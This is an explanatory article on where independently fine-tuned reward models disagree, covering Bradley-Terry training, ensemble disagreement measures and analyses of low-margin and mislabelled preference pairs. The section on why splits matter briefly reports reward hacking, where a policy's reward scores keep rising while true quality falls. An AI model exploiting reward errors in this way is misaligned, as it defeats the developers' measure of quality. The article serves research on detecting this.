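# Where independently fine-tuned reward models disagree: ambiguous and low-margin preference pairs

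## What are independently fine-tuned reward models, and what differs between them?

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a score instead of text. The score predicts how much people would like a given response to a prompt. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training assistants such as ChatGPT. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so people compare only a limited number of responses. The reward model learns from their choices, and its scores then replace human judgement for the rest of training.

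Two reward models can start from the same language model, train on the same comparisons and reach almost the same accuracy, yet rank some responses differently. Accuracy measures how many pairs a model gets right, not which ones. Two models that are each right on 70% of pairs could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 60% of them. Several research teams have trained groups of such models, called ensembles, and studied where the members disagree. Their results depend on what each team varied between members.

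### From comparisons to scores

Training a reward model starts with preference pairs. A developer takes a prompt, samples two responses from a language model and asks a person which is better. The developer then records the preferred response as chosen and the other as rejected. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

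The developer next replaces the language model's last layer, which normally turns the network's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer is much smaller and turns the representation into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which a layer added to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, computes the score from the representation of the response's final token. The new layer has to start from random weights, while the rest of the network starts from its pretrained weights.

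To connect scores with human choices, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

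The difference inside the brackets is the margin, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. On a labelled pair, the margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, so a negative margin means that the model scores the rejected response higher.

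Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and the training procedure minimises its average over the dataset. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Most developers go through the data only once, the textbook adds, to avoid overfitting.

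These formulas use only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no preference probability. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the offset can even vary from prompt to prompt, which makes raw scores from two reward models hard to compare. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows ten identically configured reward models giving widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be real disagreement about quality and some may be offset. Scores for a single response can't separate the two, but the offset cancels in the margin between two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

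Developers know that the Bradley-Terry model is a convenient simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation and notes that real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly for later optimisation to work. This is a weaker requirement than predicting correct probabilities, but two models that rank the same responses differently cannot both meet it.

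### What a fine-tuning seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. The seed changed the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. Many training runs also use dropout, which switches off a randomly chosen fraction of the network's units at each step. Every member starts from the same pretrained weights and trains on the same preference pairs and labels, including any labels that an annotator got wrong.

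These small differences affect how the loss updates the model. Each training step updates the layers beneath the output layer in directions that depend on the output layer's current weights, so a different random start changes the directions of the first updates. The order of the data matters because the update from a pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair can change the model a good deal if it arrives early, but hardly at all if many similar pairs have come first.

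Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an older kind of language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times on four text-classification tasks. They separately varied the data order and the random starting weights of the output layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters. On a paraphrase-detection task, the standard deviation of the validation score was 0.061 over all runs, 0.058 with the starting weights fixed, and 0.059 with the data order fixed, so varying either one alone produced nearly all of the spread.

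Those numbers probably overstate the effect on a reward model's accuracy. Three of the four tasks had fewer than 9,000 training examples, and some runs on them failed to learn anything. The fourth had 67,000 examples, which is closer to the usual size of a preference dataset, and its standard deviation was only 0.0028. Dodge and colleagues also measured overall performance, which can stay the same even when judgments on individual pairs change.

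### Stronger sources of variety

Some teams vary the training data as well as the seed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each pair either double weight or no weight, with equal probability, and did this separately for each ensemble member. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about half of their pairs. Coste and colleagues instead gave each member the full dataset, because smaller training sets led to worse models.

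Training reward models on disjoint preference data makes them more independent. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each part. They used one model to train an assistant and the other to check the results. But both reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data, and Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this limited how different they could be.

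The option that takes the most compute is to vary the pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights of the underlying language model and the sample of text it learns from. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied. For the largest size on a summarisation task, the mean was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Outside reward modelling, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired each of seven pretraining seeds with each of fourteen fine-tuning seeds and attributed 89.9% of the variance in outcomes to the pretraining seed.

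| What differs between members | What members still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data order only | Pretrained weights, pairs, labels | Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* |
| Output layer's starting weights and data order | Pretrained weights, pairs, labels | Coste and colleagues |
| Output layer's starting weights and resampled data | Pretrained weights, about half of the pairs | Gleave and Irving |
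| Disjoint training sets | Pretraining data | Bai and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | Network design, text corpus, pairs, labels | Eisenstein and colleagues |

Some ensemble designs need less compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, lists ensembles that train several small output networks on top of one frozen language model, and others that train a small set of added weights for each member. Results from one design may not carry over to another, so interpreting a finding that reward models disagree requires knowing which row of the table it belongs to.

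### Two kinds of uncertainty

A preference probability near 0.5 can mean two different things. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels themselves that more data would not remove. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem and gets two well-written ones, one rhymed and one in free verse, and half of the annotators prefer the rhymed one. Asking a thousand more annotators would measure the split more precisely but would not make the next person's choice easier to predict.

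Suppose a user asks in Welsh how to end a tenancy, and one of the two answers leaves out the notice period. Nearly all Welsh readers would choose the complete answer. A reward model trained on almost no Welsh comparisons may still give that choice a probability near 0.5, because it has not learned what distinguishes the better answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more labelled Welsh pairs could reduce it.

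A single reward model outputs 0.5 in both cases, but an ensemble might distinguish them. On the poems, every member would ideally output about 0.5. On the Welsh answers, five members might output 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which also average 0.5, but the spread shows that the members haven't learned which answer is better. *RewardUQ* states the assumption behind this reading, which is that each response has a fixed true reward and only the labels are random, like tosses of a biased coin. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the reward is purely epistemic.

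In practice, members learn from noisy labels, and the seed can affect how closely each one fits the noise. A more serious problem is that when members differ only in fine-tuning seed, their disagreement can reveal a gap in what they have learned only if changing the seed changes their scores. If the shared pretrained model represents Welsh badly, all five members may misjudge the answers in the same direction, and their close agreement would wrongly suggest that they can judge them well.

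### Four kinds of difficult pair

Researchers often treat "difficult" preference pairs as one category. At least four properties hide in it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A low-margin pair is one whose average margin across the models is near zero. For example, two worked solutions to 17 × 24 might match line for line, except that one ends in 408, which is correct, and the other in 418. Reward models that score mostly on tone and layout may rate the two almost equally, which would make the pair low-margin even though people agree completely that the first is better.

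A contested pair is one on which human annotators split. For example, a user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating. One response says to tell her, the other says to stay out of it, and six in ten annotators choose the first. The reward models may still all score the warmer-sounding response much higher, so a contested pair need not be low-margin.

In a mislabelled pair, one response is clearly better, but the other is recorded as preferred. For example, when asked how long to boil a soft egg, one response gives six minutes and the other forty, and a tired annotator clicks on forty. Finding the error requires rereading the pair, because a strongly negative margin is a useful hint but the models could be wrong.

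A pair is hard to learn when models fit its label late in training or never. For example, a pair might contain two short programs that count the days between dates, one of which fails on 29 February. The label is correct, and every programmer who tests the code would confirm it. But few other pairs in the dataset depend on handling leap years, so the model's predictions for this pair keep changing long after its predictions for easy pairs have stabilized.

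The word "ambiguous" is also confusing. It ought to mean that neither response is clearly better, but Wang and colleagues apply it to pairs with an average margin near zero, which describes their ten models' scores rather than the responses. In their own example, which fits both senses, a user wants help with a running routine and the two responses ask nearly the same question about what kind of running the user has in mind. The arithmetic pair above would fit only the second sense.

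Annotator agreement rates do not separate the categories either, because contested pairs and careless clicks both lower them. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Coste and colleagues imitated human disagreement by mislabelling 25% of their training pairs, which treats differences of opinion as errors. That is a reasonable way to stress-test a training method, but it provides little evidence about how models behave where people really do differ.

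### Why the splits matter

After training a reward model, developers use it to get higher-scoring responses from a second language model, the policy. They may train the policy with reinforcement learning, or sample many responses from it and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, even when the reward model has scored them too highly by mistake. According to Coste and colleagues, the reward model's scores and the true quality of the responses usually both improve at first, but then the scores keep rising while true quality falls. They call this overoptimisation, and other researchers call it reward hacking.

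Ensembles are supposed to help developers detect unreliable reward scores. If one member overrates a response and the others do not, their scores will spread apart, and the developer can lower the response's reward to account for the uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with a toy problem of three responses, in which the worst response has the highest estimated reward but also the most uncertain estimate. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing among the three with equal probability, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took it into account.

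That calculation assumes that the errors are independent across responses and centre on the truth, and that the policy has access to their typical size. These assumptions may all fail for ensemble members with a common origin. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that correlated judges add less information than their number of votes suggests. Even different origins may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) prompted four language models from different developers to act as judges, without fine-tuning them on preferences. In extended training, their average score kept rising while the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

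## How is disagreement between reward models measured?

How often two equally accurate reward models disagree depends on how much their errors overlap. They disagree on a labelled pair only when exactly one of them ranks the responses correctly. If both are wrong, they agree, because a pair has only one wrong order.

Two models that are each right on 70% of pairs can disagree on as few as 0% of pairs, if they get the same ones wrong, or as many as 60%, if their errors never overlap. If their errors are independent, the first model is right and the second wrong on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, and the reverse is true on another 21%, so they disagree on 42%.

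Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived these limits for any two decision makers, in order to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. To correct for chance they used Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on how well human raters agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_{\text{chance}}}{1 - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $a_{\text{chance}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is 0.58 when both are 70% accurate. Kappa is 1 for models that always agree and 0 for models that agree only as often as expected by chance. The correction matters because more accurate models would disagree less often by chance. Two models that disagree on 10% of pairs have a kappa of 0.76 if both are 70% accurate, but only 0.44 if both are 90% accurate, since 90% models would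 disagree on only 18% of pairs by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of judgments that the second model copies from the first, if it makes the rest independently at the same accuracy. This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ, because the mismatch limits how high kappa can go. Kappa is also noisy, so the paper recommends bootstrapping, which means resampling the test items many times and recalculating kappa each time. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

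Two reward models can have a high kappa without sharing mistakes. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, two models that always chose the better response would each score 75% and have a kappa of 1.

### Measures for a single pair

Kappa describes a whole dataset, so researchers need a separate number for each pair to find out which pairs the models disagree on. In an ensemble of $M$ models, member $i$ gives a pair a margin $d_i$ and a preference probability $p_i = \sigma(d_i)$. Across the ensemble, the mean margin is $m$ and the mean probability is $\bar p$.

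The simplest measure is how often two members rank the pair oppositely. If $k$ members score the first response higher and the rest score the second higher, the share of member pairs that conflict is

$$\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

Disagreement on a preference pair can be measured as the fraction of model pairs that prefer different responses. With ten reward models, a 9–1 split gives 0.2 and a 5–5 split gives 0.56. This measure requires no human labels, and its average over a dataset equals the disagreement rate between two models, averaged over all pairs of models.

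Another option is the standard deviation of the margins:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(d_i - m)^2}$$

Wang and colleagues use this version. Some researchers divide by $M-1$ instead, which makes the result 12% larger with five members and 5% larger with ten.

Gleave and Irving work with probabilities, because each comparison has only two possible outcomes. They use the variance of the members' preference probabilities:

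$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

This runs from 0 to 0.25, a value it reaches only when half the members output 0 and the other half output 1.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also uses probabilities but measures uncertainty by entropy. For a choice with probability $p$, the entropy is $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest when $p$ is 0.5. The divergence is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

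$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

*RewardUQ* describes how both probability measures come from splitting the total uncertainty of the mean prediction into two parts. This total is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ in the variance version and $H(\bar p)$ in the entropy version. The average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, which is the disagreement between members, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

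A fifth number often appears alongside these four. It is the closeness of the mean probability to one half:

$$U = \frac{1}{2} - \left|\bar p - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Closeness measures indifference rather than disagreement. All five members gave the two birthday poems described earlier a probability of 0.5. They gave the two Welsh tenancy answers 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which also average 0.5 even though the members disagree about which answer is better.

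| Measure | Birthday poems | Tenancy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Member pairs with opposite rankings | 0 (all tied) | 60% |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0 | 1.29 |
| Variance of preference probabilities | 0 | 0.068 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.149 |
| Closeness of the mean to one half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To find comparisons that expose errors, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained a language model to write a second response that would make an ensemble disagree about which of the two was better. If they had rewarded the model for bringing the predicted probability close to one half, it could have earned the maximum reward by copying the first response word for word, because every ensemble member gives two identical responses a probability of exactly 0.5. Copying earns nothing if the reward is the variance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence,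 since both are zero when every member gives the same probability. Closeness to one half may still help to predict errors.

The variance and the divergence usually move together, but they can rank pairs differently. Suppose two members give one pair probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, and another pair 0.88 and 0.98. The first pair has the higher variance (0.0049 against 0.0025), but the second has the higher divergence (0.021 against 0.010). For the second pair, the members put the chance that a person picks the other response at 12% and 2%, and the entropy used in the divergence gives more weight than variance to differences near certainty.

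### Offsets and scale

None of these measures uses the score of a single response, because each member's scores for prompt $x$ can include an arbitrary offset $C(x)$. The offset cancels in the margin:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Raw scores include the offset that each member adds to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose five members all give a pair a margin of 1, but their offsets for that prompt are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Their scores for either response have a standard deviation of 2.8, although the members agree about which response is better and by how much. Subtracting each member's average score over the dataset would not fix this, because the offset can change from prompt to prompt.

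Offsets also make some ways of combining scores unreliable. One cautious approach gives each response the lowest score that any member assigns to it. But if one member's offset for a prompt is far below the others', that member supplies the lowest score for every response, and the other members have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the minimum and median meaningless unless training has fixed the offsets. They fix the offsets approximately with a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair.

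*RewardUQ* uses the same penalty, because it builds a range for the preference probability from the spread of raw scores. The low end combines a pessimistic score for the first response with an optimistic score for the second, and the high end does the opposite. In the five-member example, going one standard deviation each way would give a range from below 1% to above 99%, even though every member predicts 73%.

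Banerjee and colleagues trained ten output layers on one frozen language model and checked whether offsets explained the spread in their scores. The variance of raw scores for chosen responses averaged above 4 on each of four test sets. If the layers had differed only by offsets, the variance of their margins would have been zero on every pair, but it was well above zero.

The check rules out pure offsets, but Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that the members had learned different preferences. The margins alone don't show this, because subtracting scores doesn't remove differences in scale. If one member's scores are exactly double another's, they rank every pair the same way, but one gives a margin of 6 where the other gives 3. The spread from scale differences grows with the size of the margin. If the members' scales varied by about 10%, their margins on a pair with a mean margin of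 9 would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, even if all the members ranked every pair the same way.

### Why the measures select different pairs

The logistic function is steep near a margin of 0 and almost flat at large positive or negative margins. The same difference in margins can therefore produce a large difference in probability or almost none. When the members' margins lie close to their mean $m$, a straight line approximates the curve around that point:

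$$p_i = \sigma(d_i) \approx \sigma(m) + \sigma'(m)\,(d_i - m), \qquad \sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The term $\sigma(m)$ is the same for every member, so it adds nothing to the spread. What remains is the deviation in margin multiplied by the slope:

$$\text{standard deviation of } p_i \approx s \cdot \sigma'(m)$$

The slope of the logistic function, which converts a reward margin into a preference probability, is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. The reward models' margins must therefore be spread about a hundred times as widely around 6 as around 0 to produce the same spread in probability.

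A similar approximation gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about $s^2\sigma'(m)/2$, while the variance of the probabilities is about $s^2\sigma'(m)^2$. The divergence is proportional to the slope $\sigma'(m)$ and the variance to its square, so the divergence falls more slowly as the mean margin $m$ moves away from zero.

How often two ensemble members rank a pair of responses in opposite orders depends on how far the mean margin $m$ is from zero relative to the standard deviation $s$ across members. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a member ranks the first response higher with probability $q = \Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and two members disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. This probability is 50% when the mean is zero, 27% when it is one standard deviation from zero, and 4% when it is two.

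### Three published pairs

Wang and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of their ten models' margins for three example pairs. The first is the request for a running routine described earlier. In the second, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies an address. In the third, a user asks how to study for a test, and the models score the response that the annotator rejected much higher than the chosen one.

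The table applies the formulas above to those figures.

| | Running routine | Home address | Study tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.0027 | 9.16 | −5.86 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Slope of the logistic function at the mean | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0028 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.055 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.006 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
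| Chance that two members rank the pair oppositely | about 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Closeness of the mean to one half | 0.499 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

By the standard deviation of margins, the models disagree most about the home address and least about the running routine. By every other measure in the table, they disagree most about the running routine, and by the two that use the spread of probabilities, they disagree least about the home address.

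The approximation is rough for the two wider spreads because the slope changes over the range of the margins. If the margins were normally distributed, the standard deviations of the probabilities would be closer to 0.0002 and 0.003, which leaves the order unchanged.

For the home address and the study tips, the claim about rankings holds even without assuming a normal distribution. None of ten numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean (when the standard deviation divides by ten, as here). The lowest possible margin on the home address is therefore 9.16 − 2.97 = 6.19, and the highest possible on the study tips is −5.86 + 2.25 = −3.61. All ten models must therefore have ranked each of these pairs the same way.

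Their spreads may not reflect much disagreement about the responses either. The standard deviations are 11% and 13% of the size of the mean margins, so modest differences in scale between the models could account for all of the spread. We cannot tell from a mean and a standard deviation whether they do.

The 50% conflict rate on the running routine also overstates how strongly the models disagree. A model one standard deviation above the mean gives the chosen response a 55% chance of being preferred, and a model one standard deviation below gives it 45%. The conflict rate counts only opposite rankings, so it treats this the same as a conflict between 95% and 5%.

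Formenti and colleagues measured the variance of their five models' probabilities on 37,614 comparisons that the models had not seen in training. They trained the models on separate sets of prompts, with labels from another language model instead of people, and all five had accuracies between 74.1% and 75.2%. The median variance was 0.0029, close to the 0.003 for the running routine. The top 1% of comparisons had a variance above 0.045, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the maximum variance was 0.10.

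### Choosing a measure

Counting opposite rankings suits questions about decisions, such as whether training with another seed would change which response wins. The count ignores differences in offset and scale. For prompts with many responses, Eisenstein and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to compare how two models order five responses, and they also measure how often two models pick different winners from 16 responses. Models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time on both dialogue and summarisation. A single swap at the top of the list is enough to change the winner, so these models didn't necessarily reverse most pairs.

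The standard deviation of margins measures how much reward models disagree about the size of the reward difference, which matters when a policy trains on the scores themselves. When reinforcement learning scores one response at a time, as it often does, there is no margin to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues test a method that subtracts the standard deviation of the ensemble members' raw scores from their mean, which makes it essential to fix the offsets.

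Probability-based measures are well suited to choosing pairs for people to label, because they show where the reward models differ in predicting what a person would choose.

| Measure | What it depends on | Where studies use it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings | Mean margin relative to its spread | Eisenstein and colleagues, in versions for many responses |
| Standard deviation of margins | Spread of margins, including differences in scale | Wang and colleagues; Banerjee and colleagues, as a variance |
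| Variance of probabilities | Spread of margins and the slope squared | Gleave and Irving; Formenti and colleagues |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Spread of margins and the slope | Formenti and colleagues, as an alternative |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | Disagreement, scale and any remaining offsets | *RewardUQ*; Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Closeness to one half | Mean probability only | Gleave and Irving, as a baseline; Formenti and colleagues, as an alternative |

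The choice of measure can partly determine what a study finds about close calls. The variance of the probabilities cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.25 when the mean probability is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when it is 0.95. A study that uses this variance is therefore likely to find more disagreement on close calls, even if the models' margins are equally spread out on every pair. The standard deviation of margins has no such limit, and differences in scale between models tend to make it larger on pairs with large margins.

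## Do reward models disagree most on close calls?

Reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed are most likely to pick different winners on close calls, where their average margin is near zero. But the size of their margins can vary most on the pairs that are easiest for them to rank. Both patterns appear in the ten-model study that supplied the running-routine and home-address examples.

### The ten-model study

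Wang and colleagues built ten reward models on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. The training data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which holds about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set aside 10% for validation and trained each model on the remaining pairs, about 153,000, shuffling the order each time. Then they scored every training pair with all ten models.

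The mean margin was negative on about 25% of the pairs, even though training had pushed each model towards the recorded choice. On many others, it was only slightly above zero.

Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean margin, split the list into 20 equal groups and averaged the standard deviation of the margins within each group. The resulting curve was U-shaped. The standard deviation was low and steady across the middle groups and rose towards both ends, where the models strongly supported or strongly opposed the label.

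A peer-reviewed follow-up, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, EMNLP 2024 Findings), repeated the analysis on a second dataset, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Only about 15% of those pairs had a negative mean margin, but the curve was again U-shaped.

### Why the U-shape is compatible with splits on close calls

Whether two reward models pick different winners depends on the standard deviation of margins relative to the mean margin. In this curve, the standard deviation is lowest on close calls, so using it alone to measure disagreement would suggest that reward models agree most on those pairs.

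A simple model shows how both patterns can arise together. Suppose a pair has an underlying margin $t$ that all members share. Member $i$ multiplies it by its own scale factor $c_i$ and adds its own error $e_i$:

$$d_i = c_i\,t + e_i$$

Let the scale factors average 1 with standard deviation $b$, and let the errors average 0 with standard deviation $a$. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the margins is

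$$s = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2t^2}$$

This is smallest at $t = 0$ and rises on both sides. The table uses illustrative values of $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.1$, close to those in the published examples, and assumes normal distributions.

| Shared margin | Standard deviation of margins | Chance that two members rank the pair oppositely |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.32 | almost 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
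| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.47 | almost 0 |

The standard deviation nearly doubles between a margin of 0 and a margin of 4, while ranking conflicts all but disappear.

A small margin alone does not make models disagree. If $a$ were zero, the members would differ only in scale and would never conflict, however small the margin. They can conflict on close calls because the spread in the real data does not vanish near zero margin. On the running-routine pair, the spread was about eighty times the mean margin.

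At the ends of the curve, conflicts would be common only if the standard deviation grew about as fast as the margin. For two models to conflict 10% of the time on a pair with a mean margin of 4, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.5. In the follow-up's histogram, standard deviations only reach about 1.2.

The horizontal axis of the U-shaped curve is also easy to misread, because it shows each group's position in the sorted list, not its margin. A quarter of the dialogue pairs have negative mean margins, so a mean margin of zero falls around the fifth or sixth of the 20 groups. The flat middle of the curve therefore includes many pairs that the models rank consistently, and most of the ranking conflicts should be towards the left edge of that flat middle.

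Wang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of reward models trained with several methods for handling doubtful labels. They split the validation set into 20 segments by mean margin and found that the methods differed in accuracy mainly on segments with near-zero or negative margins. Because the models differed in training method as well as randomness, this is only indirect evidence about seeds, but it fits the idea that the ranking of a strongly positive pair is hard to reverse.

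### What causes the spread at the ends?

Wang and colleagues suggest a separate cause for each end of the curve. At the negative end, they argue, correctly labelled pairs outnumber wrong ones, which keeps the models from relying too much on the wrong labels. At the positive end, the pairs may contain simple patterns that lead the models to learn superficial features. They conclude that the models tend to disagree on both kinds of pair.

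The models nearly always agree on which response is better, so "consensus" is the wrong word for this. The explanation is also incomplete at the negative end, because wrong labels would increase the spread in margins only if some models resisted them more than others.

The order of the data could produce such differences, because the pairs that a model ranks against the label cause the largest updates. A model that trained on such a pair near the end may still show the effect of that update, while a model that trained on it early may have lost most of the effect. But data order can't explain the differences at the positive end, where the updates are tiny.

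The idea that the strongest pairs contain simple patterns has better support. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the 10% of pairs with the highest mean margins, the training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, which is a typical sign of overfitting to surface features. But this doesn't show that the ten original models relied on *different* surface features, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

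Differences in scale would explain both ends of the U. Two checks could separate the explanations. The first is to divide each model's margins by its average absolute margin and redraw the curve. If the U flattens, scale was the main cause. The second is to draw the curve for held-out pairs. No model has trained on their labels, so any spread that comes from fitting the training labels unevenly should disappear.

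### Do close calls have less reliable labels?

A mean margin near zero could mean that neither response is clearly better, or that the models fail to detect a clear difference. To investigate, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. They then sorted the pairs by mean margin and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label in each group of 500.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original labels |
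|---|---|
| Highest mean margins | 95.6% |
| Mean margins nearest zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest mean margins | 16.4% |

Agreement on the close calls was 54.4%, barely above chance, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 59% for 500 pairs. On the pairs with the lowest margins, GPT-4's preference matched the reward models' rather than the annotators' about 84% of the time. The reward models had not been trained on any of these pairs, so memorised labels cannot explain the pattern.

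However, GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. In the follow-up, it agreed with human evaluators 91% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. These figures seem to come from comparisons of trained assistants' outputs, which were probably easier to judge than those in HH-RLHF, where people agreed with each other much less often.

Unless GPT-4 and the annotators shared some mistakes, GPT-4 must be more reliable on pairs with large margins, and it is probably less reliable on close calls. If it were wrong on a random 9% of pairs, it would match even perfect labels only 91% of the time, but it matched 95.6% of the labels in the strongest group. Some of the disagreement near zero margin may therefore come from GPT-4 instead of the original labels.

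Another experiment supports this. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from the HH-RLHF training set 12 times each, then sorted the pairs by the absolute margin from a single reward model.

GPT-4 judged each pair 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40%, and its splits ranged from 6–6 to 9–3 on nearly 40%. Its answers matched the dataset's labels less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half of the pairs and matched 83% of the labels.

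GPT-4 is therefore less consistent on close calls, but the relationship is loose. Even in the lowest fifth, at least ten of the twelve judgments agreed on roughly 60% of pairs. If GPT-4 was right about those pairs, many close calls have a better response that the reward model could not identify. The percentages are rough because each fifth contains only about a hundred pairs. Twelve answers from one model are also not equivalent to votes from twelve people.

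### What can a model learn from close calls?

Wang and colleagues also tested what a reward model learns from each part of the dataset. They divided the sorted training pairs into ten equal groups of about 15,000 and trained a new model from scratch on each.

| Position in the list sorted by mean margin | Typical mean margin | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below zero | Worse than chance |
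| 20–40% | Around zero | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Positive | Well above chance |
| Top 10% | Highest | Above chance, but not the best |

They call the lowest 20% incorrect data and the next 20% ambiguous data. When they reversed the labels in the two lowest groups and trained on them again, accuracy rose sharply and, according to the follow-up, became comparable to the accuracy from normal data.

The experiment is partly circular. The lowest groups contain the pairs whose labels most contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset. A new model trained only on those pairs will learn roughly the opposite and do badly on validation pairs that follow the majority pattern. This would happen whether the labels were careless mistakes or reflected the consistent, defensible views of a minority of annotators. HH-RLHF mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so some annotators may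 have preferred a refusal that others would have marked down.

Reversing the labels has the same problem, because it replaces the annotators' choices with those of the ten models. The improvement shows that the models' choices on these pairs fit the rest of the dataset better. The GPT-4 check is better evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, because GPT-4 had no part in sorting the pairs.

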